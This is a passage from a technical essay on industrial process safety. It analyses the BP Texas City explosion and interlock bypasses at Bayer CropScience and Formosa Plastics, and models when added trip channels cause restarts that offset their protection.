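Once liquid completely covers a displacer, the reading depends only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell. The transmitter was also calibrated incorrectly for this liquid, so it read below 100% even when flooded. The board operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and the backup alarm had not sounded, which seemed to confirm that it had dropped.

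He could have caught the error by comparing the flow in with the flow out. But the control system showed the two on different screens and did not calculate the difference, and neither his training nor the procedure explained how to do it.

At 12:41 pm the pressure in the tower reached 2.3 bar because the rising liquid was compressing nitrogen left in the system. The crew thought the bottom of the tower was overheating, which had happened in earlier start-ups. They vented gas to the blowdown drum and reduced the furnace fuel. The board operator was also concerned that no heavy raffinate was leaving, and he began to open the level valve. Flow started at 12:59, and by 1:04 more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it.

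The level still kept rising. The hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger that warmed the incoming feed, so the upper part of the tower heated quickly. The liquid there expanded, and vapour bubbles that had been condensing in it began to accumulate. As at Longford, an action that would have been right hours earlier now added to the danger.

At about 1:14 pm, liquid spilled into the overhead pipe. Its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves from about 1.4 to 4.4 bar, and all three opened. Over the next six minutes they released about 196,500 litres, more than twice what the blowdown drum and stack could hold. Part of it drained into a sewer, and part shot out of the stack in a geyser about 6 m high. The drum's high-level alarm gave no warning because its float was damaged.

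During those six minutes the operators fully opened the outlet, started a pump and shut off the furnace fuel, but nobody stopped the feed. The liquid evaporated as it fell and formed a cloud, which exploded at 1:20 pm. A diesel pickup truck idling less than 8 m from the drum most likely ignited it.

All 15 people killed were contractors in or near office trailers, the closest of which was 37 m from the drum. Twelve of them were among the 20 people in one double-width trailer. The trailers were there mainly for maintenance on a neighbouring unit, and none of the contractors around them were involved in the start-up.

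### Why operators filled the tower too high

Overfilling was normal practice. The CSB examined computer records of the unit's 19 start-ups from April 2000 to the day of the accident. In 15, the level rose above the transmitter's range, and in eight it stayed there for more than an hour. Level and pressure both stayed within their limits in only one start-up. BP did not treat any of the 18 start-ups before the accident as abnormal, and engineers and supervisors said they had not known about the deviations.

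Operators kept the tower's level high to leave a margin against a furnace trip. The furnace shut off automatically if the flow through it fell too low, because its tubes could otherwise overheat. The tower's level swung sharply during start-ups, and if it fell too far, the pump would lose its supply, the furnace would trip and the start-up would stop. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was active for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five.

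Such a furnace trip would not have been spurious, since the flow really would have been low. But operators' wish to avoid it led them towards a hazard that no trip covered, which was too much liquid in the tower. The unit had automatic protection against low flow to the furnace, but BP had not even set an upper limit for the tower's level.

BP's investigation, published in December 2005, identified four critical factors without which the accident would not have happened, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006). BP also stressed that following the procedures would have prevented the accident. That is true, since a 50% level with the valve in automatic would have kept the tower from filling. But crews had departed from the procedure in most start-ups for five years, and managers had certified it as up to date every year. CSB's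 position is stronger, because a procedure so rarely followed can't be counted as a safeguard.

### Handover, staffing and fatigue

The lead operator who filled the tower left about an hour before his shift ended. The entry for his work in the control room's logbook was "Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with", with no mention of how full the tower was or what remained to be done. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late and spoke to nobody from the night shift. Shift directors had concluded at a morning meeting that the start-up should not go ahead because they thought the storage tanks were full, but the crew never heard about it.

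BP knew that start-ups needed extra people. Amoco, which owned the refinery until it merged with BP, had found in 1996 that incidents were ten times as likely during start-ups as in normal operation, and the guideline BP inherited called for additional experienced staff. Yet one board operator was running three units. BP estimated that keeping all three steady took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift, not counting any start-up work. The day supervisor left at 10:47 am because of a family emergency, and no one who knew the unit replaced him.

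The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 straight days and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB concluded that fatigue had probably contributed, partly by making the crew focus on the pressure instead of its cause. This finding is less certain than the others because it is based on work schedules and general research on fatigue. Crews had also overfilled the tower many times before. Fatigue may help explain why nobody noticed the rising level for three hours, but it doesn't explain why the crew started with the level so high.

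### Instruments that nobody treated as critical

Before the restart, operators had reported that the level transmitter and the sight glass needed repair. The sight glass had been too dirty to read for years. Supervisors decided there was no time to fix the transmitter during the shutdown and postponed the repair until after the start-up. On 22 March a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the alarms, again for lack of time, and then initialled the checks as complete.

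The transmitter failed because it was wrongly calibrated, and the backup alarm, a separate device, failed because its parts were worn. But the same neglect let both faults persist, so the failures were not independent.

The blowdown drum's alarm shows the limits of proof tests. Technicians often tested it by pushing the float up with a rod, which confirmed that the switch worked but not that the float would rise in liquid. After the accident, investigators found a hole in the float.

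A safety review of the relief system had judged overfilling not credible because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm, but nobody then classed these instruments as safety-critical. BP had no record of any work on the transmitter in the five years before the accident.

### What the Baker panel added

In August 2005 CSB urged BP to commission an independent review of safety at its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five. It was not asked to find the causes of the explosion, so its findings can't be used to check CSB's account of the start-up. But it found significant process-safety problems at every refinery, which makes it hard to blame the accident on one bad crew or one neglected unit.

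The panel also concluded that BP's management had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for evidence of good process safety, as Izundu reported in Oil & Gas Journal. Injury rates mostly reflect common accidents such as falls. A tower can overfill during many start-ups without hurting anyone, so the warning signs were in the start-up records.

The panel found that operators and maintenance workers at Texas City had averaged 27% overtime over four years, which it considered excessive and a sign of understaffing. This adds some support for CSB's finding on fatigue beyond one month's work schedule.

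### Too few trips

The tower had no automatic shutdown or interlock for high level. The CSB lists this among the root causes and states that such controls would have prevented the unsafe level. It recommended that BP fit its distillation towers with multiple level indicators and suitable automatic controls. Britain's Health and Safety Executive had already recommended an automatic device, such as one that shuts off the feed, after a similar overfilling at Milford Haven.

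The CSB's claim holds only if the trip would have worked. A trip that relied on the existing transmitter or the jammed switch might well have failed with them. It would have needed its own sensors, and technicians would have had to test them properly.

Because of the way crews started the unit, even a reliable trip set near the top of the transmitter's range would have acted in at least 15 of the 19 start-ups. That is about three times a year, which is too often for low-demand mode. Crews used to running the tower high would probably have seen most of these as nuisance trips, since a level of 3 or 4 m in a 52-metre tower does no harm unless it keeps rising. Unless BP had stopped the swings in level, operators would have been tempted to bypass the trip.

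Spurious trips would have been a minor problem by comparison. In the Norwegian field data, a level transmitter has a safe failure about once in 27 years. If every such failure stopped the feed, the trip would have acted on a real high level about 80 times for each false trip caused by its sensor. Poor maintenance would have made that ratio worse, and the valve would have added more false trips, but the benefit of fitting the trip would still have far outweighed them.

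Texas City therefore suggests that the harm a spurious trip can do depends on how safely a plant can restart, but it is poor evidence for having fewer trips in general. On this unit, a false trip that shut down the tower would have led to another start-up with the same habits and the same instruments.

### Would a restart after a trip have been as dangerous?

Some of the conditions on 23 March came from the long shutdown. Maintenance had emptied the tower, so the crew had to refill it, whereas a trip would normally have left liquid in place. The shutdown also put the operators on a schedule without days off. After a brief stop, they would have been better rested and less likely to take over a half-finished start-up from another shift.

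Most of the other conditions would have been the same in a restart after a spurious trip. The faulty instruments, the overloaded control board, the habit of running the tower level high and the stack without a flare were there all the time. The trailers were also there throughout that winter, because they served work on another unit. The unit had nineteen start-ups in five years, nearly four a year. Major maintenance would require far fewer, so most of them must have followed shorter stops. Operators overfilled the tower in nearly all of them. This is the best reason to think that a restart after a spurious trip would have carried much of the same risk, although it is an inference from the number of start-ups, not a count of what preceded each one.

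Other cases suggest that the problem went beyond this tower. In December 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a distillation tower during start-up while its outlet valve was closed. A newly installed level transmitter had failed. Liquid reached the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces. Towers can also overfill in other circumstances. In 1994, another tower in the Texas City unit overfilled when an undiagnosed blockage stopped the flow out of the bottom, and operators struggled to control the level for 24 hours. A high-level trip would have been useful in both cases.

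### What changed afterwards

*CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) lists the trailers first among six safety issues. BP's rules called for a special analysis of any trailer within 107 m of a process unit. The team that reviewed the double-width trailer had no training in the method and attached a drawing of the trailer's interior in place of the analysis. Nine more trailers arrived without any review. BP also skipped the formal safety review before start-up, which would have required managers to confirm that all nonessential people had left the area.

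After the accident, BP banned occupied trailers from zones where an explosion could reach them and moved many staff to a building outside the refinery. The industry's siting guideline, from the American Petroleum Institute (API), had set no minimum distance and relied largely on data about ordinary buildings damaged by earthquakes, bombs and storms. In 2007, at CSB's urging, API issued a separate standard for portable buildings, Recommended Practice 753. In 2010 it issued two more standards that CSB had asked for, Recommended Practice 754 on process-safety indicators and Recommended Practice 755 on fatigue.

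The refinery had passed up several chances to replace the blowdown stack. OSHA cited a similar stack there as unsafe in 1992 but withdrew the citation in a settlement. In 2002 engineers asked whether a new flare line should be large enough to serve this unit as well, and managers chose the smaller pipe, which saved $150,000. The accident later cost more than $1.5 billion. Afterward, BP reviewed the 22 blowdown systems at its five US refineries, found that 17 handled flammable material, and pledged to eliminate all those that vented to the open air.

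OSHA fined BP $21 million, then its largest penalty ever, for 301 violations. CSB also criticised OSHA for choosing which sites to inspect largely by their injury rates, the same measure that had misled BP. CSB called for more inspections by specialists and a rule requiring companies to assess the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts before making them. According to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*, the Baker panel recommended that BP's board report publicly on its progress and on the company's process safety.

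BP sold the refinery to Marathon Petroleum in 2013. CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025), which marked the twentieth anniversary of the explosion, links it to a more recent accident, the fatal naphtha fire at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio.

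## Why are safeguards often switched off when a plant starts up?

Some protective functions would keep a stopped plant from starting, so operators have to suspend them until it is running. Operators also bypass safeguards for convenience, when a function that is working correctly holds up a start or a routine job. Engineers often say that repeated spurious trips lead operators to distrust a function and switch it off. Investigators have documented bypasses for convenience in detail, but there is little direct evidence that operators bypass safeguards out of distrust.

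### The start-up override

A pump can overheat and wreck its seals if no liquid flows through it, so designers often fit a trip that stops the pump at low flow. Before the pump starts, the flow is zero, so the trip would prevent it from ever starting. A start-up override suspends the trip until the flow is established.

In a simple design, the start button also starts a timer. The logic solver bypasses the low-flow trip for, say, 30 seconds and then restores it. If a closed valve is still blocking the flow, the trip stops the pump before it overheats. In another design the operator holds the button down until liquid flows, as operators at Longford may have had to do.

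A brief override adds little risk because it ends before the hazard can do much harm. But a low-temperature trip on a reactor or a low-level trip on an empty vessel may need an override for hours while the crew heats or fills the equipment. Operators often apply and remove these longer overrides by hand, so they can forget to remove one. A fault that the trip would have caught can also occur while the override is on.

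### What the standard asks of a bypass

IEC 61511 allows a plant to keep running with part of an SIS bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. One such measure is an operator who watches a second gauge and has the authority to stop the unit. The plant must authorise and log each bypass, indicate in the control room that it is active, set a maximum time for it, and have written procedures for applying and removing it. The 2004 American version of the standard, quoted in CSB's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches.

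The time limit matters because a bypassed function fails on every demand. The single-channel function in the earlier worked example had a PFDavg of 0.0044. A bypass lasting 1.6 days a year would double that. The effect is larger if the bypass coincides with start-up, when demands may be more frequent. Suppose the function is off for one day of start-up a year, and demands are nine times as frequent on that day as on any other. About 2.4% of all demands then occur while it is bypassed. Its overall chance of failing on demand rises from 1 in 230 to about 1 in 35, which takes it from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1.

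CSB's digest on start-ups and shutdowns is stricter than the standard. It advises that crews must not bypass critical safety devices while troubleshooting during a start-up or shutdown. This makes sense as a rule against improvised bypasses, where a crew removes a safeguard to get past a problem it doesn't yet understand. It can't apply to a pump's low-flow override, because the pump would never run without it.

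### Instruments ranged for normal running

Operators also override trips during start-up because instruments are less reliable then. Engineers usually choose an instrument's range for the conditions it will measure most of the time, since a narrow range gives a finer reading. The level transmitter at Texas City, which covered 1.5 m of a 52-metre tower, was an extreme case.

Flow is often hard to measure during startup. Many flow meters measure the pressure drop across a plate with a hole in it, which varies with the square of the flow. At a tenth of full flow, the pressure drop is only a hundredth of its full value, so a small transmitter error can hide a real flow or indicate one that doesn't exist. A low-flow trip may then act when the flow is adequate, or fail to act when it isn't. The reading also depends on the fluid's density, which changes as the plant warms up.

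### Bayer CropScience, 2008

Bayer CropScience's plant in Institute, West Virginia, made the insecticide methomyl. The process left a waste liquid that still contained methomyl. A heated vessel called the residue treater decomposed the methomyl so that the plant could burn the liquid as boiler fuel. This reaction gives off heat. At about 135°C, the methomyl decomposed almost as soon as it entered the vessel, so its concentration stayed below about 0.5%. In a cold vessel, it would accumulate, and warming the vessel later could start a runaway reaction.

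Three interlocks guarded against this by keeping the feed valve closed until the vessel was hot enough, its pressure was below a limit and a pump was circulating the liquid. But the heater was too small to reach the required temperature, according to CSB's preliminary findings, and defeating the interlocks had become normal practice. Some operators bypassed them and opened the valve by hand when the vessel was about five degrees short. The decomposing chemicals then supplied the rest of the heat. When CSB released its final report, it said that managers had known about the bypassing.

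In August 2008 the crew restarted the unit with a new vessel and a new control system. Staff had been unable to finish calibrating instruments because the solvent flow was too low. The new screens showed some quantities in different units, and operators stuck paper conversion sheets to the console. One operator told the CSB that at first they were "pretty much guessing" at the amounts to feed.

The wrong proportions of solvent upstream kept the methomyl from crystallising, so the liquid fed to the residue treater contained as much as 40% methomyl instead of the usual 22%. Laboratory samples taken further upstream had contained up to eight times the permitted concentration, but the crew did not look at the results.

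At about 4 am on 28 August, an operator opened the feed valve to the residue treater, which was cold and nearly empty. The crew had skipped filling it with clean solvent and heating it. Operators had bypassed the temperature interlock, and the control system's programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed. The night shift did not tell the day shift that the feed was on.

When an operator started the circulation pump at 6:14 pm, the vessel held about 4,900 litres at 60–65°C. The temperature soon began to climb. By 10:25 pm it had passed 140°C and a high-pressure alarm had sounded. Staff in the control room suspected a blocked vent and sent two workers to look. The vessel exploded at 10:33 pm, killing both. The authorities told more than 40,000 residents to stay indoors.

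Either interlock, had it not been bypassed, should have kept the valve closed at 4 am. Neither measured concentration, so they could not have detected that the feed was too rich, but they would have kept it out of a cold vessel where it could build up. Operators had adopted the bypass to make up a shortfall of about five degrees, but it removed the protection completely. Fourteen hours into the feed, the vessel was still about 70 degrees below its operating temperature.

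CSB's report is inconsistent about how staff could bypass the safety interlocks. One passage says this needed a password that the board operators did not have, while another says the lack of password control in the new system let staff do it. Either way, a password would not have fixed the heater. But if the crew had been unable to bypass the interlocks, they could not have started the vessel in the usual way, and managers would have had to deal with a problem that, as CSB's chairman told Congress in 2009, they had long known about.

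### Formosa Plastics, 2004

At Formosa's plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, an operator bypassed an interlock during a routine job. The plant made polyvinyl chloride (PVC) in 24 reactors. After each batch, an operator on the lower level opened a valve at the bottom of the reactor to drain the cleaning water. The interlock held this valve closed whenever the pressure in the reactor was above about 0.7 bar, as it was during production.

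The plant's previous owner, Borden, had a good reason for making the interlock easy to override. If a reaction was getting out of control, operators could connect the reactor to an empty one through the bottom valves, which would relieve the pressure and improve the cooling. But the pressure would be high in such an emergency, so the interlock would hold the valve closed. Borden therefore provided air hoses and connections that let operators open the valve anyway. A supervisor had to authorise their use but did not have to be there.

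On 23 April 2004, operators were cleaning one reactor while the others were making PVC. According to Clarke, the operator on the lower level apparently went to the wrong reactor, which was in the same position in a neighbouring group of four. The valve there would not open, so he used the air hose to open it. Flammable vinyl chloride poured into the building and exploded minutes later, killing five workers.

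The interlock had worked correctly. The valve's failure to open was a sign that the operator was at the wrong reactor, but he could not easily check. Operators on the two levels had no means of communication, so he would have had to climb the stairs to ask. Formosa had also abolished the post of group leader, whose duties included overseeing the bypass procedure. Operators still needed authorisation to bypass the interlock, but nothing physically prevented them from doing so without it.

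This was not a start-up or a restart, but it shows a difficulty with any emergency override. The means of using it has to be within reach every day.

### Hazard studies that assume a running plant

Hazard studies had covered both of these processes before the accidents. In a typical HAZOP, the team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and asks what would happen if there were more flow than intended, less flow, no flow, higher pressure and so on. The intended condition is usually steady running, so "no flow" counts as a deviation even though every start-up begins with it. The team may then list a trip as a safeguard even though operators will have to override it during start-up.

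Bayer's 2005 study team wrongly assumed that the interlocks would be active in every operating mode and that operators followed the written procedure. It was apparently unaware of the heater problem, although managers knew about it. The team therefore judged the protection against a runaway reaction adequate. A 1994 study had also relied on the interlocks and had not considered start-up or shutdown. The 2005 team noticed that the unit had no SIS and that operators could change the control program without authorisation, but did not recommend restricting their access.

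The team covered 37 sections in 12 meetings of about six hours each, or less than two hours per section, and most of the operators assigned to it attended for only a few hours. CSB considered this too little time for such a complex unit.

At Illiopolis, a 1992 study by Borden recommended direct supervision of the bypass and something more robust than the air hoses. A 1999 review accepted the existing arrangement, and Formosa never updated the study after buying the plant. According to Clarke, neither the study nor the review examined reactor cleaning. He describes a similar gap at Geismar, where the review of the new valves apparently did not consider switching between the two heat exchangers. A 2006 study there identified the danger of overpressure, but the follow-up secured only the valves of the exchanger in use, and the standby exchanger later burst.

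Jarvis and Goddard found weaknesses in hazard analysis in 33 of the 57 large losses that did not come from mechanical-integrity failures. Their category also includes poor process design and failure to learn from earlier accidents, so these 33 losses did not necessarily involve hazard studies that overlooked start-up. The evidence that hazard studies focus too much on steady operation comes more from investigations of individual accidents. Some companies now run separate hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs) on start-up and shutdown procedures.

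### Do spurious trips lead to bypassing?

Ye states, without giving data or a source, that a high spurious trip rate undermines operators' trust in a function and may lead them to bypass it, temporarily or permanently. The claim is plausible, partly because operators who expect a trip to be false may well be right. In the earlier example, a 1oo2 function tripped spuriously 0.035 times a year. If a real demand comes once a century, 78% of its trips are spurious. For a 2oo3 function with the same demands, the share is 8%. An operator would still be wrong to bypass the 1oo2 function, because the other 22% of its trips are responses to real demands.

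Experiments show that people respond less to unreliable alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had volunteers work on a task while alarms sounded. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten volunteers responded roughly as often as they expected the alarms to be true.

Results from real workplaces are less clear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied warnings that two aircraft were getting too close. Nearly half were false, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. Controllers could see the aircraft on their screens and often acted before the alert. A process operator with good instruments may be in a similar position,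 but not during a confusing start-up.

Neither study is about trips. An alarm works only if someone responds to it, whereas a trip acts by itself. Operators' distrust of a trip can weaken its protection only if someone bypasses it beforehand or restarts the plant afterwards without finding the cause. Either takes a deliberate decision, often by more than one person, and we can infer little about how often people make such decisions from an experiment on ignoring alarms.

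The accidents described here don't fill the gap, because in all three people worked around protection that was working correctly. The vessel at Bayer really was too cold, and the pressure at Formosa was too high. Operators at Texas City kept the level in the tower too high because they wanted to avoid a furnace trip that would have been justified. Formosa's operator may have thought the valve was faulty, which would bring his case closer to distrust, but Clarke's account doesn't establish this.

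The nearest example is a different device at Bayer, an analyser fed by sixteen sampling points around the methomyl unit. It was meant to warn of leaking methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. In May 2008 the analyser malfunctioned and gave spurious alarms. Technicians investigated but had not solved the problem by August, and the analyser was still out of service on the night of the explosion, with a tank of the chemical about 20 m from the residue treater. Staff in the plant's emergency centre thought the analyser was working and would warn them of a leak. False alarms therefore preceded the loss of this safeguard, but it was lost through an unfinished repair, and it was only an alarm that could not trip any equipment.

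Insurance data can't settle the matter either. Jarvis and Goddard found that a safety-critical device had been unavailable or had failed in 16 of the same 57 losses. However, they count deliberately bypassed devices together with badly maintained ones and do not report whether spurious trips came before any of the bypasses. For now, distrust after spurious trips is a reasonable concern with some support from psychology, but not an established cause of major accidents.

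### Alarm floods

An alarm that is still switched on can also fail as a safeguard if it is one of hundreds, because operators may miss it. Engineers set most alarms for normal running. When a unit trips or starts up, its flows, pressures and temperatures leave their normal ranges together, and each can set off an alarm. Many of these alarms are correct but show only that the unit has stopped, which the operator already knows.

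The best-known alarm flood came before the explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reported that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one alarm every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes. Under ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator counts as a flood.

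The alarms were also poorly prioritised, so the important ones did not stand out. The operators needed to see that liquid was entering a column but not leaving it. An overview of the process might have shown them this, but HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* notes that the screens did not provide one. It concludes that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective.

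Most of these alarms were genuine, so better sensors or more voting would have removed few of them. The upset had lasted about five hours by the time the pipe broke, so the final 11 minutes can't explain everything that went wrong. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators had most of those five hours to decide whether to shut it down, but by the last few minutes alarms were arriving faster than anyone could read them.

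## When does a spurious trip cost more safety than the added protection buys?

Adding a channel that can trip the plant by itself reduces missed demands but causes more needless restarts. It improves safety only if it prevents more accidents than the extra restarts cause. Adding a second channel to a single-channel function almost certainly improves safety. Whether 1oo2 voting is safer than 2oo3 is much less certain, because it depends on how often restarts end in accidents, which no one has measured well in process plants.

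### A required limit without a formula

Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511-1 requires the safety requirements specification, which sets out what each function has to do, to include the "maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each SIF". The standard gives no formula for this rate, and even Ye's formula does not show where the limit should be. To set it on safety grounds, a designer also has to know how many spurious trips a given improvement in PFDavg is worth.

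Some engineers doubt that the limit has much to do with safety. IEC 61508 treats spurious activations as safe failures. Cenosco's *SIS Spurious Trip Calculator*, a software company's guide to comparing sensor and valve arrangements, says that spurious trip calculations rarely include safety, because a spurious trip brings the process to a safe state. Risknowlogy's *Spurious trip level (STL) versus SIL*, from another company in the field, argues instead that an unwanted shutdown is dangerous because the plant has to start up again. Ye agrees, and is concerned about bypassing, lost production and the mistakes people may make while they investigate the trip and restart the plant.

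Cenosco's argument holds only while the plant stays stopped. Closing a feed valve may be safe at first and still lead to a dangerous restart hours later. "Safe failure" is a reasonable name for a failure that does not stop a function from acting, but the name is a poor reason to leave restarts out of the calculation.

### Forty-two restarts for one accident

The following model is a deliberately simple one made for this comparison, and does not come from a standard or a published study. Let D be the number of demands per year. Let r be the chance that a stop and the restart after it end in an accident comparable to the one the function should prevent. Then:

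accidents per year ≈ D × PFDavg + (D + STR) × r

The first term counts the demands that the function misses. The second counts all the stops, justified or not, and multiplies them by the risk of each. The stops after real demands happen under every arrangement, so they cancel out when we compare two arrangements. The one with more protection and more spurious trips is safer as long as r stays below this value:

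break-even r = D × (reduction in PFDavg) ÷ (increase in STR)

Suppose a demand occurs once every ten years and the channels are those in the earlier worked example. Going from 1oo1 to 1oo2 lowers PFDavg by 0.0041, which prevents about 0.00041 accidents a year. It also adds 0.0175 spurious trips a year. That is 42 extra restarts for each accident prevented, so the second channel is worthwhile unless more than 1 restart in 42 ends in a comparable accident.

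Choosing 1oo2 over 2oo3 is a much worse trade-off. It lowers PFDavg by only 0.000046 but adds 0.034 spurious trips a year, so each accident prevented comes with about 7,400 extra restarts. A site with 200 such functions would avoid one accident in roughly 1,100 years and go through those 7,400 restarts in the same period.

The next table gives the accidents per million years for one function, at four values of r.

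| Arrangement | r = 1 in 100 | r = 1 in 1,000 | r = 1 in 10,000 | r = 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1oo1 | 1,613 | 556 | 450 | 439 |
| 1oo2 | 1,375 | 159 | 38 | 26 |
| 2oo2 | 1,885 | 977 | 886 | 877 |
| 2oo3 | 1,038 | 130 | 39 | 30 |

With no protection, the model gives 100,000 accidents per million years. Even if 1 restart in 100 ended in disaster, a single-channel trip would prevent 98% of those accidents. Restart risk therefore rarely justifies having no trip, though it is a reason to arrange the channels well.

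When r is 1 in 1,000, about three quarters of the accidents under 2oo3 voting follow stops that real demands made necessary. Better voting can't prevent those accidents, so reducing them requires safer restarts.

### How far the break-even points move

The figure of 1 in 42 is fairly robust to uncertainty in the failure data, but the figure of 1 in 7,400 is not. The latter depends on the small difference between two nearly equal PFDavg values, so a modest change in either value can change it greatly, as the common-cause corrections from the Norwegian field data show.

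| Assumption | 1oo2 beats 1oo1 if r is below | 1oo2 beats 2oo3 if r is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base case | 1 in 42 | 1 in 7,400 |
| Common-cause term doubled for 2oo3 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The same, with β at 15% instead of 5% | 1 in 47 | 1 in 430 |
| One demand a year | 1 in 4 | 1 in 740 |
| One demand a century | 1 in 420 | 1 in 74,000 |
| Only 1 missed demand in 10 causes an accident | 1 in 420 | 1 in 74,000 |
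| Missed demands cause accidents ten times as severe as restarts do | 1 in 4 | 1 in 740 |

The demand rate matters because a safety function that is seldom needed has few chances to prevent an accident, while its sensors and valves can fail and trip the plant in any year. Adding channels to a function that is very rarely needed may therefore add little protection and make the plant restart more often.

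The model also assumes that every missed demand becomes an accident. In a plant with several layers of protection, a relief valve or an operator may still prevent the accident, which lowers the break-even point. The accident a trip prevents can also be more or less severe than one caused by restarting. A low-flow trip may only save a pump from damage, while the restart puts the whole unit at risk. Another trip may prevent a large toxic release, which may be far worse than a typical start-up fire.

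Because the model treats r as fixed, it can understate the benefit of added protection. A function that stays active during start-up can make the restart safer, as a reliable high-level trip would have done at Texas City.

### Guessing r for a process plant

Judging by the accident counts examined earlier, a one-day restart adds as much risk as 8 to 22 extra days of normal running. Calculating r from this also requires the accident rate in normal running. If a unit has a comparable accident once in 1,000 years of steady operation, r is between 1 in 46,000 and 1 in 17,000. If it has one every 100 years, r is between 1 in 4,600 and 1 in 1,700. Both accident rates are assumptions, and the multipliers used to get the 8 and 22 days are close to guesses.

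All four values are far below 1 in 42, so two channels would still be safer than one even if the values contained a large error. Some of the values are above 1 in 7,400 and others are below it, so either 1oo2 or 2oo3 could be safer in the base case.

Even an industry average would not settle the question for a particular unit, because crews, instruments and procedures differ, as does the number of neighbouring units that a trip disturbs. Practice does not necessarily make start-ups safer, as the repeated overfilling at Texas City shows. One of the 19 start-ups there ended in disaster, but 1 in 19 is not a usable estimate of r, because investigators examined that unit only after the disaster.

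### What a reactor trip costs in safety

Nuclear regulators have worked with something like r for decades. In their risk studies, an unplanned reactor trip is an "initiating event", the first step in a possible chain of failures. A reactor keeps producing heat after a trip, so other equipment has to cool it. Analysts calculate the probability that this cooling fails and the core is damaged, given a trip. Idaho National Laboratory's *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses such conditional probabilities to judge real incidents.

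The NRC's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) lists average values for American plants. To get them, analysts ran a risk model of each plant with the event happening once a year, ran it again with the event never happening, and took the difference in core damage frequency.

| Event | Core damage per event, boiling-water reactors | Core damage per event, pressurised-water reactors |
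| --- | --- | --- |
| General transient (an ordinary trip) | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Loss of main feedwater | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Loss of the condenser for removing heat | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Loss of offsite power | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 8,900 |
| Loss of a vital direct-current supply | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 1,100 |

Pressurised-water reactors had 228 ordinary trips in 304 reactor-years of operation, or about three per reactor every four years. At these rates the whole American fleet would have had some 72 ordinary trips a year and only about three losses of offsite power, but the losses of power would have contributed about six times as much risk of core damage. The NRC developed the index partly because a plain count of unplanned trips could not show whether a rise mattered. Any spurious trip rate that treats all trips as equal has the same weakness.

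Conditions on the day can also make an ordinary trip much more dangerous. In January 1996, operators tripped a reactor by hand from about 80% power because they expected to lose the vacuum in the condenser. Ice then forced them to take a cooling-water pump out of service, and a backup feedwater pump failed for an unrelated reason. The NRC put the conditional probability of core damage at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ (about 1 in 4,800), more than 250 times the average for an ordinary trip. Although this trip was deliberate, a spurious one would have needed the same pumps.

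### Testing a reactor too often

Some nuclear studies have calculated the point at which extra protection does harm. *Determination of the Optimal Surveillance Test Interval for Shutdown System Number 1* (Cho and Jiang, 2006) models a shutdown system with 2oo3 voting at a plant with a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design. While technicians test one channel, a false signal from either of the other two can trip the reactor, so more frequent tests cause more spurious trips.

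They traced one route from a spurious trip to core damage. When the reactor trips, the plant's own generator stops and the plant has to draw power from the grid. The grid may fail at that moment, partly because it has just lost a large generator. This happened in 10 of the 2,617 trips in the operating data they used. After they added the chance of faults in the plant's own switchgear and transformers, the probability that a trip leads to a loss of main power was 0.0045. The probability of core damage after such a loss was 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two gives a core damage probability of about 1 in 2 million per spurious trip, close to the NRC's averages for ordinary trips.

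In the base case, total core damage risk was lowest at 61 tests a year, but meeting the reliability target for the channel logic took about 72. A plant that aimed only to meet the target would therefore test more often than was best for safety. The gap is small enough that errors in the failure data could close it, so the existence of an optimum is more certain than its exact value.

Kim, Martorell and colleagues, in *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, found the same pattern for tests of the main steam isolation valves at a boiling-water reactor. These valves can close at the wrong time during a test and trip the reactor. With a test every three months, the faults that the test detects account for a core damage risk of 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ a year, against 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ from the trips it causes. The two risks are equal when tests are about 50 days apart. One plant in their data tested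 every two weeks, which by this calculation did more harm than good. In an NRC example for the same kind of valve, the best interval is about two months, and waiting slightly longer adds little risk.

None of these probabilities should go into the process-plant model. They are for core damage at plants with several backup cooling systems, and they come from risk models because core damage is far too rare to count. They also cover what can go wrong after the stop, whereas much of the concern in a refinery is about the restart. A process company could copy the method, though, by listing what has to work after a trip of each unit, estimating how often each item fails, and calculating r for that unit instead of using an average.

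### Designing for several goals at once

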